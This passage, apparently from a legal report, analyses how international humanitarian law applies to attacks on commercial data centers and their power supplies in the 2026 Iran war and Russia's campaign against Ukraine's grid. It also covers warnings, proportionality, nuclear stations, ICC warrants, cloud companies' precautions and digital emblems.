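The March 11 list, which included data centers owned by Microsoft and Google, came from Tasnim, a news agency that The Intercept calls "quasi-official". According to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, Tasnim wrote that Iran's legitimate targets were expanding as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". A list without attack times is of little use to people who work at the sites, because they cannot stay away indefinitely. It is more useful to a cloud customer such as a bank, which needs to move its files only once. The list could therefore have served as a general warning to cloud customers, provided they could tell whether Tasnim was speaking for the armed forces.

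On March 14 the Guards warned the United States to "evacuate all American industries in the region", Human Rights Watch reports. An outlet affiliated with the Guards published a graphic with several firms' addresses in Dubai's financial district. A drone apparently hit an office and retail tower in that district the same day. The firms on the graphic could have used the addresses to decide which offices to close, but they could not have known how long to keep them closed. Staff and customers of restaurants and shops in the same buildings might never have seen the graphic.

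The March 31 statement looks most like a real warning. The Guards told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces and told residents within one kilometer to evacuate, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. They gave about a day's notice, far more than the workers at Skoda received. But the evacuation advice applied "across all countries in the region", according to The Statesman's *Iran warns it will attack US firms in region on April 1*. Nobody could clear a kilometer around every office of 18 large companies, and the Guards gave no indication of when it would be safe to return.

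The list was also a poor guide to what Iran attacked next. On April 1, a drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, although Amazon was not on the list. The next day, Iranian state media claimed a strike on a site in Dubai belonging to Oracle, one of the listed companies.

The Korean War warnings were also general, but they described kinds of places, such as bridges and power plants, that people could recognize and avoid. The Guards listed companies instead. They called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", an accusation that does not identify the buildings where the firms allegedly did this work. Tesla was on the list, so the evacuation advice could have applied equally to a car showroom or a data center.

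A warning can be lawful even if it frightens civilians. Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and in the *Galić* case the ICTY held that terror must be the principal aim. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman therefore distinguish warnings from unlawful threats by the intention behind them.

The March 31 statement was mainly a threat, though it included safety advice. Quartz quotes the Guards as saying, "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed." This made the attacks depend on what the United States and Israel did next, which suggests that Iran wanted to deter or punish the killing of its leaders. The statement is not enough to prove an unlawful threat of terror, because Iran's main aim may have been to stop the assassinations. It did not tell people which buildings to leave, and even a precise warning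 would not have made a civilian data center a lawful target.

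## May an attacker strike the power supply instead?

A data center stops without electricity, so an attacker that wants to shut down an army's software could hit a power plant, substation or power line instead of the data center. The law allows this only if the plant, substation or line is itself a military objective. The blackout may also harm far more civilians than a strike on the data center would.

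An attacker cannot avoid the legal protection of a civilian data center by striking its power supply instead. If the data center has no military use, a generator that serves only that data center has no military use either.

### When power equipment is a military objective

Power equipment must meet the same two conditions as any other object. Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) that a plant or substation that supplies armed forces makes an effective contribution by its use. In a follow-up article for the Institute, he adds that any military use above a trivial level is enough.

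According to the US *Law of War Manual*, electric power stations matter so much to wartime communications, transport and industry that they "usually" qualify as military objectives. Giorgou and Zeith (2023), legal advisers at the ICRC, start from the opposite presumption in *When the lights go out*. They treat equipment that supplies civilians as civilian unless the evidence shows otherwise. They also require a close connection with the fighting, such as supplying power to a headquarters, an air-defense radar or a munitions factory. A power line to an army's targeting servers would fit these examples well.

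The two positions are closer than they look, because the sentence in the American manual is a generalization and the manual still requires evidence about the particular plant.

An attacker must judge separately whether each plant, substation and line is a military objective. Schmitt holds that if an attacker can strike the parts of a grid that the armed forces rely on without striking the rest, the rest remains civilian. Giorgou and Zeith say that the law prohibits classifying a country's whole grid as a military objective, and that attacks based on such a classification would most likely be indiscriminate.

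An attack on any one power plant must offer a definite military advantage, even if every plant on a grid contributes something to the army's supply because their electricity flows into the same network. When one plant out of many goes down, the operators can reroute power from the others, and armed forces usually have priority for whatever is left. Giorgou and Zeith point out that this priority reduces the attacker's gain and increases the civilian harm.

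### Three ways to supply an AI data center

Suppose an attacker has good evidence that an army runs its targeting software in an AI data center. Backup equipment can power the site for two days, and repairs to the main supply would take five, so losing the main supply would stop the software for three days. The table compares three kinds of main supply.

| Main supply | Is it a military objective? | Who loses power | Time the software is down |
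|---|---|---|---|
| A generator that serves only the site | Yes | The data center, for 3 days | 3 days |
| A substation shared with a town of 40,000 | Yes | The data center for 3 days, the town for 5 | 3 days |
| The national grid, serving 20 million | Not as a whole; each part needs its own evidence | Much of the country, for 5 days or more | 0 to 3 days |

If the attacker hits the generator, civilians lose the data center's services, such as storage of hospital records, and anyone working at the generator is in danger. But the servers and their data probably survive, so a customer whose only files are there gets them back when the power returns. If the attacker only needs the software offline for three days, the generator may well be the less harmful of two lawful targets, and the attacker would then have to choose it over the building.

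The shared substation is also a military objective because the army's software depends on it. It keeps that status even though the town uses far more of its power, but the town's use increases the expected civilian harm. The backup equipment protects the servers but not the town's homes, so the town would be without power for longer than the army would be without its software. In mild weather, with working pumps and a hospital generator, residents might suffer little harm that counts under the proportionality rule, but in a hard winter some could die of cold.

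Giorgou and Zeith list illness from bad water among the injuries that an attacker must count. They also count disease and deaths that result from displacement, but not displacement itself. Mere inconvenience does not count either, but Schmitt argues that Additional Protocol I's separate duty of "constant care" for civilians covers some of these lesser harms. An attacker would then have to ask whether it could achieve the same result without cutting off the town's power.

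The duty to choose the less dangerous target can also apply within a grid. Schmitt gives the example of an attacker that could cut power to a military facility by hitting either the power plant or the substation that serves it. The attacker need not choose the less harmful strike if that strike would be riskier for its own forces or less likely to succeed.

An attack on the national grid is hardest to justify. It consists of many attacks on separate objects, most of which have nothing to do with this data center. The government could also send the remaining power to the site, leaving millions of people without electricity while the targeting software kept running.

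The duty to warn also applies to most attacks on a power supply. Schmitt thinks nearly all of them "may affect the civilian population" because people lose service, a broader reading than the Harvard manual's. But he thought warnings were probably not feasible for Russia's strikes in 2022, because Ukraine could have used the warnings to move its air defenses.

### Iraq, Yugoslavia and Eritrea

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition attacked Iraq's electricity system. The Pentagon said that electricity supported radar sites, nuclear weapons production and the refrigeration of biological weapons. It said the coalition had to disrupt "virtually the entire Iraqi electric grid" to cut off these users, because Iraq could otherwise have rerouted power around the damage.

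The loss of Baghdad's electricity disrupted water and sewage treatment and set off typhoid and cholera epidemics, according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). Human Rights Watch questioned whether the harm from the attacks was proportionate, whether the damage to the water supply violated the ban on starvation, and whether the coalition could have chosen other targets, given its control of the air.

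The Pentagon's point about rerouting has some merit. Schmitt accepts that part of the grid can become a target before the armed forces use it if their future use is highly likely, and he mentions cases where military operations make that use inevitable. If destroying one substation would certainly reroute an air-defense network's power through another, the second might become a target too. But it is hard to believe that this was true of nearly every part of a country's grid. Under the Pentagon's reasoning, civilian harm also grows with each further strike, because cutting off the armed forces' last alternative supply cuts off civilians' supply too.

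By 2003 the United States had changed its approach to Iraq's grid, partly because of the criticism. Coalition forces struck facilities that distribute power but not those that generate it. They also used carbon fibers, which short-circuit equipment without blowing it up. Human Rights Watch still criticized individual attacks.

NATO attacked Yugoslavia's power system during its 1999 air campaign. One target was a transformer station that supplied an important command center and the network coordinating Yugoslavia's air defenses, which makes it a good example of a single object with a known military user. A report to the ICTY's prosecutor found no basis for opening a formal investigation into the attacks on the power system, which is weaker than a finding that they were lawful.

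The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's decision on the Hirgigo plant is the clearest ruling that a power station was a lawful target, even setting aside its disputed remark about pressure to end a war. The Commission also recognized that some power stations would not be lawful targets, such as one separate from the main grid that supplies only medical facilities. Hirgigo was still being tested when it was bombed, so probably few people depended on it yet. The case is therefore little help in judging how large a blackout is too large.

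### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power supply began with hacking. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and the US Justice Department later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on the grid. Its missile campaign began on October 10, 2022, and Russia has started a new one every autumn since. The table lists some of the recorded effects.

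| Date | Attacks | Effects on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2022 | 70 missiles, 5 drones | More than 30 people killed or injured; about 3 million without water for the day |
| March 22 to August 31, 2024 | 9 waves | 18 killed, 84 injured; blackouts of 12 hours or more a day in some cities |
| Winter of 2025–26 | 256 strikes | Millions without heat, power or water for long periods, in temperatures as low as −21°C |
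| October 13, 2026 | 26 energy sites badly damaged | At least 600,000 people without power |

The casualty and water figures for 2022 are from Human Rights Watch (2022). *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) cites UN monitors for the 2024 figures and President Zelensky for the October 2026 figures. The UN monitors also found that the 2024 attacks had destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter.

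The count of 256 strikes comes from the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU classifies russia’s strikes on Ukrainian energy infrastructure as crimes against humanity*, so it is one side's figure. Of those strikes, 151 hit substations and the others hit hydroelectric, thermal, and combined heat and power plants.

Russia told the UN Security Council in November 2022 that it was striking energy infrastructure that helped supply Ukrainian military units. This could be true of some sites. David Crane, a former war crimes prosecutor quoted by WTOP, says an army may attack a power grid if the attack "directly affects a valid military target", but that Russia's widespread attacks do not come close to being legal.

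In October 2022 Schmitt wrote that many of the strikes were undoubtedly unlawful, but that there was not enough evidence to call the campaign indiscriminate or say its primary purpose was terror. Five weeks later he reached both conclusions. He reasoned that Russia had hit so many sites that it could hardly have verified each one as a military objective. The attacks had also had little effect on Ukraine's military operations while using up Russia's missiles, so he considered terror the most likely explanation.

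The first conclusion is more secure. Russia might also have wanted to slow arms production or draw Ukraine's air defenses away from the front, so an attack with little military effect may still have had a military purpose. But neither aim would excuse Russia from checking what each substation supplied.

According to the Lowy Institute, the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had earlier found the attacks disproportionate and a war crime of excessive harm. The Commission now goes further and finds that Russian authorities intentionally attacked civilian objects and committed crimes against humanity, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), a press release of October 26. It relied on the accounts of 255 people who had lived through the winter, and on doctors, Ukrainian authorities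 and private organizations. One man in Kyiv tried to stay awake at night for fear of freezing to death in his sleep.

The Commission's reasons for calling the sites civilian vary in strength. *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the Commission as citing the wide geographic spread of the attacks, their effects on the population and the fact that some of the objects "have a civilian use". The spread is good evidence that Russia was not choosing targets by military use. The civilian use is weak evidence, because a power plant can serve a city and still be a military objective. The Commission's evidence about heating is more persuasive, because it found that commanders knew the heating plants they attacked in large cities were indispensable to civilians in winter.

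Adamski, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law in Focus*, contrast Russia's strikes on the grid with Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries. They argue that Russia timed its attacks to coincide with winter rather than with military offensives, while Ukraine hit facilities that supported Russia's armed forces and caused limited civilian harm. Their argument is sound for refineries that supply military fuel. But they also defend strikes that reduce Russia's oil revenue, an argument most states reject.

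They wrote in 2025 that Ukraine had not targeted civilian power plants. The UN Commission has since examined Ukrainian attacks on energy infrastructure in Russia and occupied territory, but could not investigate their effects because Russia refused access. There was a blackout near Vladimir during the strike on Yandex's data center there. If the drones caused it and Ukraine could have foreseen it, Ukraine had to include any resulting injuries in its estimate of civilian harm, even though it was not aiming at the grid.

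### The International Criminal Court's warrants

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, has issued four arrest warrants over the strikes between October 10, 2022, and March 9, 2023. The first two, in March 2024, were for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June the court added Sergei Shoigu, who was defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

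All four face the same three charges:

| Crime | What the prosecution must show about the accused's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Directing attacks at civilian objects | Intended to attack objects that were civilian |
| Causing excessive incidental harm | Knew that the harm would be clearly excessive |
| Other inhumane acts, a crime against humanity | Intended great suffering or serious injury, and knew of or intended the wider attack on civilians |

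The first two charges cover different kinds of site. In *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the International Criminal Court's judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive for any installation that was a military objective. The prosecution therefore does not lose its whole case if some substations turn out to have supplied the Ukrainian army.

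The charge of a crime against humanity concerns the whole campaign. The prosecution must prove a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, in this case one that followed a state policy. The International Criminal Court's *Article 8 War crimes*, an extract from its official list of the elements of crimes, adds that the accused must have known that their conduct was part of such an attack, or intended it to be. A strike on a data center's substation could be a war crime, but it would almost never meet this test by itself.

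The crime of attacking civilian objects has traditionally been hard to prove because courts often have to infer what the accused knew and wanted, according to the American legal site Lawfare. In *Strategy of darkness*, Renault (2026) describes evidence that could help prove intent. Russian officials and state media presented the destruction of the grid as a way to force Ukraine to negotiate, and only senior commanders could have allocated so many long-range missiles and coordinated the waves of attacks. More recently, the UN Commission cited an August statement in which the Russian Defense Ministry promised further strikes and warned, "In winter you will freeze," according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

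That statement came more than three years after the period covered by the warrants, so it is better evidence of Russia's present campaign than of what the four men intended in 2022. A statement about forcing negotiations suggests that Russia wanted civilians to suffer, but it does not show that a particular substation had no military user.

The warrants also rely on the rule that a commander who failed to control his forces properly can be responsible for their crimes even if he did not order them. For a military commander, it may be enough that he should have known what his forces were doing. This would help the prosecution if it could not find the orders.

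The warrants have less authority than Renault suggests by calling them a "ruling" that clarifies the law. The judges decided only that there were reasonable grounds to believe the accusations, and no court has yet tried the accused. The warrants' contents are secret, so outsiders cannot see how the judges assessed individual plants. Russia is not a member of the court, and arrests are unlikely unless the accused travel to a member state.

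Lawyers still disagree about how far criminal law reaches. On Just Security, the director of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic reported that the clinic had studied 22 Russian drone and missile attacks and concluded that they probably amounted to four crimes against humanity and five war crimes. The director also noted that no international tribunal had yet convicted anyone over unlawful drone and missile attacks. In *Russia’s Strikes on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure as a Crime Against Humanity* (November 2026), Schmitt considered whether the campaign is both a war crime and a crime against humanity. His articles on the first winter of strikes had focused on targeting rules and war crimes.

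### The Iran war and water supplies

Just Security reported in July that, after the interim ceasefire in the 2026 Iran war collapsed, American strikes hit energy sites in Iran, and Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait. At least some of the targets on both sides had military significance, but all of them also served civilians.

A power plant's legal status depends on what it supplies. President Trump's threat to bomb power plants in response to Iranian fire at ships tied the strikes to Iran's conduct instead.

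Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination, so Article 54 of Additional Protocol I is also relevant to the attacks there. It protects objects indispensable to civilians' survival, including drinking water installations. If the ICRC is right that the article is largely customary law, most of it binds Iran too. Giorgou and Zeith extend its protection to power equipment that other indispensable objects need to work. A power plant that runs a city's desalination pumps would be one example.

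The article's main ban applies only to attacks made for the specific purpose of denying civilians or the enemy the sustenance that an object provides. An attacker that destroys a power plant to deprive a city of water violates the ban, but one that destroys it to stop an army's data center has a different purpose, even if the city still loses its water.

The article also makes an exception for objects used in direct support of military action. Even then, an attacker may not strike them if it should expect to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. In November 2022, Schmitt relied partly on this limit to argue that Russia's campaign would eventually violate the article even if Ukraine's forces used the grid and Russia was not trying to deprive civilians of water.

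That argument gives civilians better protection, but it does not fit the article's wording easily. The main ban covers only attacks made for a particular purpose, and the limit on starvation and displacement qualifies an exception to that ban. A government could reply that the article does not cover an attack with a different purpose.

Displacement is no longer only a theoretical concern. In early 2026, Kyiv's mayor advised residents who could leave to go to the countryside, where they could heat their homes with wood or coal, according to JURIST's *Russia attacks on Ukraine energy grid cause severe harm* (2026). The treaty's limit mentions food and water but not heat. However, the ICRC accepts in its commentary that shelter or clothing may be indispensable in some climates, and Schmitt applies the same reasoning to electricity for heating.

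For data centers, the proportionality rule will often lead to the same result. Suppose a power plant in the Gulf supplies both a data center with military users and the desalination pumps of a city of 500,000. If the city has two days of water stored, repairs would take ten days, and no other supply is available, the attacker should expect widespread illness and deaths. Stopping one data center for a few days would almost never justify that, whatever the attacker's purpose. The result might be different if the pumps had their own reliable generators.

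### Nuclear power stations

The Salt Lake Tribune article proposes special treaty protection for power grids. The treaty currently singles out only three kinds of works "containing dangerous forces": dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Under Article 56, a party may not attack them, even if they are military objectives, when the attack may release those forces and cause severe civilian losses.

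A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. An attacker trying to shut down a data center would rarely meet the second condition, because it could usually attack the data center itself or the power line connecting them. Even if the protection ends, the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply.

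Article 56 binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Those three must follow a weaker customary rule, which requires "particular care" to avoid a release and severe civilian losses but does not ban an attack outright. Neither rule gives special protection to uranium enrichment plants or nuclear research sites, because the only nuclear sites they cover are stations that generate electricity.

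The treaty also prohibits attacks on other military objectives at or near a nuclear station if they may cause a release and severe civilian losses. Such an attack is allowed only if the objective regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and the attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The customary rule also calls for particular care in attacks on installations near the station.

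This matters for data centers because AI companies need large, steady supplies of electricity. Being near a reactor does not make a data center immune from attack. Suppose one runs an army's targeting software and stands two kilometers from the reactor. Article 56 would not forbid the strike if a small, accurate weapon could destroy the servers with no realistic danger to the station. It probably would forbid the strike if the weapon might go astray and damage the reactor's cooling system.

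Ukraine's drone attack on Sberbank's Balakovo data center, which is near a hydroelectric plant and a nuclear station, raised this problem in practice. Even if the data center was a military objective, Ukraine had to consider whether a drone that missed or was shot down could cause a radiation release or break the dam. The attack's legality depends on what Ukraine should have expected beforehand, so the lack of reported damage to the two plants does not settle it.

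An attacker can also endanger a nuclear station without hitting anything near it. Global Rift explains that reactors need outside electricity to cool their fuel even after they shut down, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has repeatedly inspected the substations that supply Ukraine's plants. A substation many kilometers away may be too distant to count as "in the vicinity" under Article 56. But if an attacker could foresee that destroying it might cause a radiation release, the resulting deaths and illness would count as civilian harm under the proportionality rule. Attacking a substation that supplies both a military data center and a reactor's cooling pumps would therefore be very hard to justify.

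## What must the defending state and cloud companies do to protect civilians?

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I applies to the side that may come under attack. That side must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions needed to protect civilians. Lawyers call these measures passive precautions. The ICRC's study of customary law states the duty in more general terms. Just Security treats the duty as binding on the United States, which has not joined the Protocol.

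*Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) explains that the duty also applies to digital infrastructure. In practice, an army should find out who else uses a data center before it moves its software in.

Feasibility depends partly on military needs, as it does for the attacker's precautions. An army under missile attack need not shut down its air-defense software because a bank uses the same servers. But if it has suitable computers at a military site and chooses a commercial data center to save a little money, it can hardly claim that separating its software from civilian systems was not feasible.

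An attacker keeps all its own duties even if the defender violates Article 58. Suppose an army has a spare military site but installs its targeting software in a building that also stores hospital records. The army has probably violated Article 58, but an enemy that bombs the building must still take into account the patients who may die if the records are lost. Quéguiner also argues that both sides must take precautions.

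A defender that breaks the law by putting military software on the same servers as hospital records benefits to some extent, because the records make an attack harder to justify. But giving the patients less protection for that reason would punish the wrong people, since they did not choose where the army put its software. A state that deliberately uses the presence of civilians to shield a military objective commits a separate violation under Article 51. Renting cloud servers for their speed would not normally amount to that.

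The objection does reveal a weakness in the duty, because an army has a military reason to keep its computing among civilians. Moving that computing to a site of its own would make it easier to attack lawfully.

It is unclear which state must act when an army uses servers abroad. If American forces had used Amazon's sites in the UAE, the UAE would have had control over the civilians nearby, but the United States would have decided where to run its software. The sensible answer is that each state must do what it can. The United States could have chosen another site, and the UAE could have refused permission or moved essential services elsewhere. UNIDIR wants states and companies to clarify how they divide these responsibilities.

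### Decisions made in peacetime

A state cannot move a large data center in the week before an invasion. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that civilians' safety in a war may depend on earlier choices about where to put data centers and how to protect them.

Gabija Grigaitė argues on the ICRC's law and policy blog that the principle of precaution can require action in peacetime. Her example is a large military training area that Lithuania plans near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The government reportedly found twelve residential buildings and one commercial building inside the site. But the official note on the plan gives no figures for the surrounding population and does not mention nearby power, water or medical facilities. Grigaitė thinks the government should have addressed both, although IHL sets no minimum distance between military sites and civilians.

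This is good advice, but it is less clearly a legal obligation. Article 58 refers to "the parties to the conflict", whereas the Protocol's article on teaching IHL expressly applies in peacetime too. Grigaitė relies mainly on the "preventive logic" of the law.

A commercial data center is normally a civilian object when it opens, so Article 58 does not stop a company from building one in a city. The armed forces' later choice of where to run their software is more important.

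### Keeping military and civilian computing apart

Civilians are safest if the armed forces have their own data centers. South Korea has one, the Defense Integrated Data Center. According to Just Security, this separation kept North Korean attacks on the center in 2017 from affecting civilian data or services. Those were cyberattacks, so they do not show what a missile would do to the center's neighbors, but a missile that destroyed the center would not also destroy civilian servers, such as a bank's.

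An army that depends on a cloud company can still ask for separate hardware. Amazon makes the Pentagon modular data centers, which are self-contained units that can operate in places with little infrastructure. An attack on one of these units at a remote military base would put few civilians at risk. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether Amazon's Gulf sites separated military work, if they did any, in a similar way.

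Military and civilian servers have to be physically separated to protect civilians from bombs. Passwords and virtual partitions stop one customer from reading another's files, but they do not protect those files from a fire. A locked room gives limited protection because, on the majority view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a military objective. Putting the army's servers in a separate building protects civilians much better.

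UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires strict physical separation. Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025) recommend in *From hackers to tech companies* that companies separate military and civilian assets "to the extent feasible". Hickey and colleagues say that many companies may be unable to do this at present, because a government that buys an ordinary commercial service may share systems with other customers.

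That is a fair excuse for a small army buying a standard product, but much less convincing for the Pentagon. Its joint cloud contract is worth $9 billion, according to RUSI, and Microsoft already reserves groups of data centers for the Pentagon.

Hickey and colleagues also suggest that companies label military workloads. A label could help a company keep military software out of a data center that hospitals depend on, but it would not protect the building from an explosion.

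If an army has to share a data center with civilians, it can at least choose one where an attack would do less harm. Just Security suggests avoiding data centers that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. Sharing a building with video game companies would endanger far fewer people.

But a government can only do this if it knows where essential services run, and RUSI finds that most governments do not know in enough detail. Cloud companies can also move work between sites, so if an army chose a building without hospital records, the company would have to make sure that none were moved there later.

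### Location and physical protection

Building data centers away from homes reduces the danger to civilians from explosions, smoke and missed shots. But it can conflict with military needs, because some AI systems need computers close to where soldiers use them. An army could meet both needs by putting a small site on a base outside town, but this is harder for a large AI cluster that needs a lot of electricity.

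*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls on governments to spread data centers over a wider area and treat them as critical infrastructure. RUSI reports that the European Union, Britain and the United States already classify them as critical or essential infrastructure. That status can bring stricter security rules under domestic law but does not change whether a site is a military objective under IHL.

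Large data centers are difficult to hide and extremely expensive to protect against weapons, according to UNIDIR. Russian operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment, and DIESL expects underground sites to become more attractive. Reinforced walls pose little risk to people nearby. An anti-aircraft battery beside a data center may stop drones, but it is a military objective, so it could attract attacks.

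### Copies of data abroad

In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government moved its core systems to American cloud providers, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. DIESL therefore describes Ukraine's most critical state data as relatively well protected. Estonia prepared in peacetime by setting up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important state data under its own legal control.

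A copy of the data abroad prevents permanent loss, but to keep a service running, the foreign site also needs working software, enough computing power and a connection to users at home. The owner must trust the host country not to cut off access.

Russia, by contrast, has data localization laws that require companies to store Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, and Western sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. Yandex provides cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses, so its data centers have become large single points of failure.

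Russia has some spare capacity at home. After the October strikes, Yandex moved some of its work to three other Russian cloud providers. The national grid operator puts the country's total data center capacity at 4.2 gigawatts, but a large share is for cryptocurrency mining and cannot run a bank or government service.

Russia's localization policy is hard to reconcile with the aim of Article 58. The government could argue that data stored abroad would be exposed to hostile states. That concern is reasonable for countries that have sanctioned Russia, but it does not explain why the government could not allow encrypted backups in a friendlier country.

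Gulf states have similar rules for some government data. Abuwasel explains that these rules also affect accountants, logistics firms and other companies, which must keep their data in the country to bid for government contracts. After a strike, moving the data abroad may be illegal, and it may also be impossible if the servers have burned and the backups were in the same region. A government could easily solve the legal problem by writing a wartime exception before it is needed and allowing companies to copy their data abroad in advance.

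Hosting a foreign army's software is riskier for a country than hosting civilian records. UNIDIR warns that if a state at war runs its targeting system in a neutral state, its enemy may feel compelled to strike there, which could widen the war. A state that moves both military software and civilian records abroad should therefore keep them at separate sites.

### The case for sharing a cloud

Armed forces use commercial clouds for computing power that they cannot easily provide themselves. Israel argues that large technology companies offer storage and capabilities, such as advanced AI chips, that state-owned data centers alone could not match. UNIDIR says that only commercial providers can currently work at the scale modern armies need. RUSI reports that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud.

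This is a strong argument for buying computing power from companies, but a weaker one for putting soldiers' software and hospital records in the same building, because a company can install the same chips at a military-only site. The main obstacle to such a site is cost. An army can rent thousands of chips from a shared cloud for a week and then stop paying, whereas chips reserved for the army may be idle for much of the year. For a poor country fighting an invasion, this could make full separation impracticable.

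The other main argument for shared use is resilience, but civilians get that from having several sites, whether or not they share them with the army. A global cloud company can move work away from a damaged site, and Ukraine expanded its digital public services despite Russian attacks. Buzatu argues that putting military data and AI models in a shared commercial cloud makes attacks on civilian infrastructure easier to justify and the harm harder to contain.

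SMEX, the Lebanese digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Schools, hospitals and payment systems depend on them, it says, and the civilian damage from destroying them at present probably far outweighs the military advantage. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them to the electric grid and sewage systems.

This overstates current law. Parts of an electric grid can be military objectives, and so can a data center that runs an army's targeting software. SMEX seems to accept this, because it also calls on governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets".

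Its demand for strict separation between military and civilian computing is more useful. States could agree to give data centers special protection, provided no armed forces use them. Without that condition, every army would have a reason to move its most valuable software into a protected data center.

### What companies must do and what they risk

Article 58 binds the parties to a conflict, which cloud companies normally are not. A company that hosts an army's software beside a hospital's records therefore does not violate the article, though the state using the service may. States can pass the duty on through contracts or regulation, for example by requiring a provider to keep military work in certain buildings.

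IHL applies to company employees when their actions are connected with an armed conflict. Rodenhäuser and colleagues give the example of cyber operations, in which civilians must respect the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. States must also do what they can to prevent violations by technology companies' staff within their jurisdiction.

Companies have a financial reason to care about these rules, because they may get no compensation after an attack. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables in Cuba that the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War to disrupt Spanish military communications. The cables belonged to a British company, whose agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages. The tribunal decided that the United States owed the company nothing.

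Abuwasel concludes that claims over the 2026 strikes are very unlikely to succeed. This is probably right in practice, since suing a foreign state is difficult. But the tribunal was ruling on what it considered a legitimate act of war, so its decision gives much less support to a state that unlawfully destroys a civilian data center.

Customers may also demand refunds. In 2017, Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The company had promised a result, and the courts considered the disruption foreseeable because the war had begun before the company signed the contract. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to treat cloud companies the same way. The argument is weaker for contracts signed before March 1, 2026, when no one had yet bombed a commercial data center.

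Ordinary insurance often excludes war damage. A company may have a claim against the country that hosted its data center if an investment treaty requires that country to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments. Hickey and colleagues warn that national security exceptions may limit such claims during a war.

### When employees lose their protection

People who work for a cloud company are civilians, even if the company has a defense contract. An enemy may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If in doubt, the enemy must presume they are protected.

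Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three requirements. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to harm protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be part of a coordinated operation that does. And it must be designed to support one party to the conflict at another's expense. The table applies this test to five kinds of work. States and lawyers disagree about the borderline cases.

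| Employee's work | Direct part in hostilities? |
|---|---|
| Repairing the cooling system at a shared data center | No |
| Selling storage to a defense ministry | No |
| Improving a general AI model that soldiers also use | Very probably not |
| Adjusting a targeting model for a particular planned attack | Probably |
| Hacking the enemy's air defenses during a raid | Yes |

A data center's civilian workers, such as the technicians who repair its cooling system, keep their civilian status even if the building is a lawful target because it runs an army's software. An attacker may not target them, but an attack on the building that incidentally kills them may still be lawful if it complies with the rules on proportionality and precautions.

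UNIDIR expects that armies may need more civilian engineers near the front to maintain their systems. Rodenhäuser and colleagues say states should avoid bringing civilians so close to the fighting where possible. A state that does so should make them members of its armed forces or at least tell them about the risks and their legal obligations.

Companies can reduce the risk that an enemy misjudges their work. Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies make clear what they will not do for military customers and train staff to be careful in public statements. If an engineer boasts online about helping to win a battle, an enemy may mistake an ordinary maintenance job for military support.

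### Secrecy about customers

Large cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they run each customer's work, for good reasons that include privacy and protection against hackers. As a result, RUSI points out, armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a particular site, or how much. When in doubt, they must legally presume that the site is not a military target, but an attacker may assume that it is.

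Companies could declare that their sites are civilian, as Hickey and colleagues advise. A company could announce, for example, that one data center supports 40 hospitals and has no military customers. But declaring nine of its ten sites civilian would draw attention to the tenth. The company would also have to keep military customers out of the declared sites, which is difficult if customers can use the servers without saying what for.

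A company could instead disclose which essential services run at each site, without mentioning military users. This would help a careful attacker estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians. It would also help an attacker that wanted to hurt civilians, so companies might prefer to give the information privately to a neutral body such as the ICRC.

### Marking and registering protected sites

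The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an online counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. Its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the emblem would mark the digital systems of hospitals and humanitarian organizations to show that IHL protects them. On July 9, 2026, the ICRC presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

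The emblem is a cryptographic signature attached to a digital system. A military hacker who came across a hospital's server could check the signature and learn that the server was protected. Samit D'Cunha and Vignati, who work on the project at the ICRC, say that this check must not alert the hospital, because hackers who wanted to stay hidden might otherwise skip it. As with the physical emblems, the authority responsible for each use would decide when and where to display the emblem, without needing approval from a central body.

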